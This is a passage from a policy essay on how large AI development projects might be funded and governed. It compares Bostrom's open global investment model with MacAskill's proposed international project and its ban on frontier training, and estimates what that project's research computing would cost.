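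He also suggests that governments help in ways that cost less at first, such as promising to buy a very large number of chips at a future date, which would give chip makers a reason to expand. A US agency would need special permission from Congress to make such a promise, as it would for a multi-year contract.

### Leaving the money to investors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AI development to companies and having people, pension funds and governments all over the world buy shares in one or more of them. This would avoid the need for large government budgets. Some of the money could come from existing state funds, so legislatures would not need to find it in their annual budgets. Bostrom considers the present system a partial version of this model.

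Bostrom worried that few private investors could supply the hundreds of billions of dollars that labs might need. Anthropic's $117.6 billion share sale has since made this less of a concern.

Governments would control the companies through law rather than public budgets. Bostrom thinks the US government could still block a dangerous product, or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. But he admits that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI advances quickly, so officials might need to work closely with the company or even inside it.

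The model is less effective at funding research that nobody wants to buy. A company's charter could let it put the public good before profit, but Bostrom notes that a rival may offer whatever a more careful company refuses to sell. He therefore leaves open whether there should be several companies or only one.

His model also has a legal advantage for foreign investors. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes private property, including shares that foreigners own, whereas Congress can override a treaty with a later law. Britain helped develop the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. A government asked to put $20 billion into MacAskill's project might consider that precedent.

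### If the project had no private rivals

The argument that a public project must fall behind applies only if the project has to keep pace with private rivals, and MacAskill's proposal would remove most of them. Members of his project would ban frontier training outside it. His draft treaty defines frontier training as any run above 10^27 operations, about 50 times what GPT-4 used. Companies could exceed that limit only if the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the resulting models could not meaningfully automate AI research.

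The project's budget would then no longer depend on how fast American labs grow, but it might depend on spending by countries outside the agreement. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments, so it would have to outspend the strongest outsider by a wide margin. China could join, but he assumes it would not be a founder. One Chinese company, Alibaba, said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Bostrom thinks it very unlikely that the United States and China would both close their own projects in favour of a joint one.

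MacAskill's project would get its lead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those companies would otherwise do. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably spend about $80 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that is for research, matching their research computing would cost $40 billion. The table shows what larger runs might cost if all research computing grew in proportion. It assumes that the United States pays $52 of every $90, because 10% of the shares would be free.

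| Research computing, compared with both labs in 2026 | Total for the year | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $40 billion | $23 billion |
| Three times | $120 billion | $69 billion |
| Ten times | $400 billion | $231 billion |

The smallest US share is close to NASA's whole budget, and the largest is close to Apollo's peak share of the economy. A ban would therefore make rapid budget growth less important, but the project could still be extremely expensive from the start.

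If the ban also held outside the membership, the project could work towards a fixed goal at its own pace, and falling chip prices would bring that goal closer every year. For example, if the goal needs chips that would cost $1 trillion today, a project with a flat budget of $100 billion a year would have enough computing in its tenth year at today's prices, but in its sixth if chips became 30% more cost-effective annually. The oldest chips might need replacing by then. Better training methods could shorten the wait further.

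Legislators might not keep paying $100 billion a year without a rival to fear. American spending on space flight and foreign aid grew fastest when the country feared the Soviet Union. A monopoly would also make it harder to judge whether the project was spending its money well, since nobody else would be building comparable models. The project's budget might then depend mostly on what finance ministries would accept, or on how much its investors expected to earn.

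Relying on investors would create a conflict over safety. MacAskill wants a monopoly partly so that the project can pause for months if its models become dangerous. Shareholders waiting for profits would have a reason to oppose a long pause, especially if the project needed to sell more shares soon afterwards. A project funded by annual votes would lose no sales by pausing, and if it had no rivals, it could be delayed by a late budget without losing its lead.
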